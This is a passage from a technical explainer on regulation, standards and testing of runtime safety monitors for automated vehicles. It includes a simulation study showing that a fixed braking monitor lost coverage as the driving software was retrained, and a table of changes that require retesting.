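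In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026). Monitoring in service here means that manufacturers report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). A manufacturer could comply with this duty without having a runtime safety monitor, which is software in the car that forecasts a violation.

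None of these accounts mentions compulsory fuzz testing or a limit on lost alarms. A manufacturer could still use both as evidence in a safety case, but would have to justify the limit. It may also have to explain any evidence from simulation, because a proposed amendment of June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the limitations of each simulation toolchain. The rules are still changing, and proposals from October 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, include generating evidence for the safety case among the subjects that need further work.

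The European Union has separate rules for approving fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedures and technical specifications, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. A few months before the Commission issued the regulation, its research centre held a workshop on testing such vehicles. In the workshop report, *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles*, Kriston, Hamon and colleagues (2023) said that testers treated vehicles as black boxes and tried only a limited set of scenarios. They also called for certification criteria covering both natural perturbations and deliberate attacks.

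Industry standards give more detail about monitoring, and Sharifi notes that many regulators use them as a baseline when deciding whether to allow autonomous vehicles on public roads. ISO 21448 deals with vehicles that work as designed but are still unsafe, for example because fog exceeds a sensor's capability. According to Sharifi, it emphasises continuous observation during operation, so that the vehicle can respond as it approaches the limits of its intended function. UL 4600, a standard for fully autonomous products, requires a safety case and the ability to monitor and assess the system while it operates. Both standards call for scenario-based testing, simulation and field tests, but Sharifi mentions no numerical limit for a monitor in either.

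Sharifi argues that the forecasting monitor could help manufacturers meet the monitoring requirements of both standards. That is plausible, but having a monitor does not show that it is robust.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, has sections on testing AI components, designing metrics and thresholds, and the role of quantitative targets. Another section covers retraining, revalidation and reapproval after release. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles*, a trade article, describes simulation, scenario replay and robustness tests as indispensable tools for this kind of validation. By ISO's own description, the document does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to contain a ready-made lost-alarm limit for a forecasting monitor. (Deliberate tampering falls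 under another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles.)

The developer has to turn the calculated limits into claims in the safety case. For the lane-keeping car, one claim might be that the monitor loses at most 5% of its true alarms under the disturbances in the field logs. The paired tests on new drives would support this claim, and the fuzz tests would show which combinations of faults remain dangerous. The claim should also include the version of the driving software used in the tests.

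### When to test again

Terrosi and colleagues tested what happens when the driving software changes and the monitor stays the same. They trained a neural network to drive a car in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions at successive stages of training. The monitor used lidar and geometry, without machine learning, to brake when an obstacle was closer than the stopping distance.

They combined 150 starting points with four traffic conditions and four random seeds, which made 2,400 scenarios. Each version first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The program then replayed exactly the same driving actions with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This prevented an earlier false alarm from slowing the car and changing what happened next. Terrosi and colleagues call the share of crashes that the monitor prevented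 its coverage. These are their results for the second and fifth versions:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Second | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Fifth | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
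| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice of both | Second | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| Twice of both | Fifth | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

The fifth version was safer than the second in all four conditions without the monitor, but more dangerous in all four with it. With twice the vehicles, it crashed 26% less often than the second version without the monitor, but 18% more often with it.

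This happened because training mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version caused 0.18 fewer crashes per kilometre than the second when neither had the monitor, but the monitor also prevented 0.21 fewer crashes per kilometre when used with the fifth version. The remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. A developer who combined the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor's coverage on the second would have underestimated the average crash rate with the monitor by 39%.

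Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. The car was very unsafe, they trained it only once, and they report no confidence intervals. In normal traffic, the two versions with the monitor differed by only 4%, which is well within chance for 600 runs. The fall in coverage is better evidence because it is much larger and similar in all four conditions.

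The monitor was also far from ready to deploy. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. At ten steps a second, a rate of 0.5% means one false alarm every 20 seconds on average. The experiment left out any crashes that needless braking might have caused.

Still, one example disproves the assumption that safer driving software always makes the whole vehicle safer. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the driving software and the monitor together after every change to the learned component, though they acknowledge that this is much more work than testing each separately. Another reason to test them together is that the forecasting monitor takes the component's outputs as input, and a new version of the component may produce patterns absent from the monitor's training data.

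Other changes can also invalidate an earlier result:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the driving software | The mix of dangerous situations and the pattern of component errors | Closed-loop tests on new drives |
| New monitor weights or alarm threshold | Every lost-alarm and false-alarm rate | Replay, fuzzing and closed-loop tests on new drives |
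| New sensor, filter or data connection | The size and timing of the disturbances | Field measurements, then replay and fuzzing |
| New city, season or type of road | The list of weak contexts | The analysis of operating conditions, then tests in any new weak context |
| New emergency manoeuvre | Whether an alarm comes early enough | Paired runs with the intervention on and off |

After an update to the driving software, replaying old recordings is not enough to test the monitor. The old version drove the car in those recordings, so they don't include dangers that only the new version creates. Replay is still useful for comparing two monitors on the same driving software.

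The developer should also test again when field data contradict the figures used to set the acceptance limits. If dangerous situations occur once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day should meet about ten a day. If the reports show 20 a day, the monitor can miss only 0.5% of them instead of 1%. The monitor in the earlier example already missed 0.5% on clean inputs, which would leave no allowance for lost alarms.
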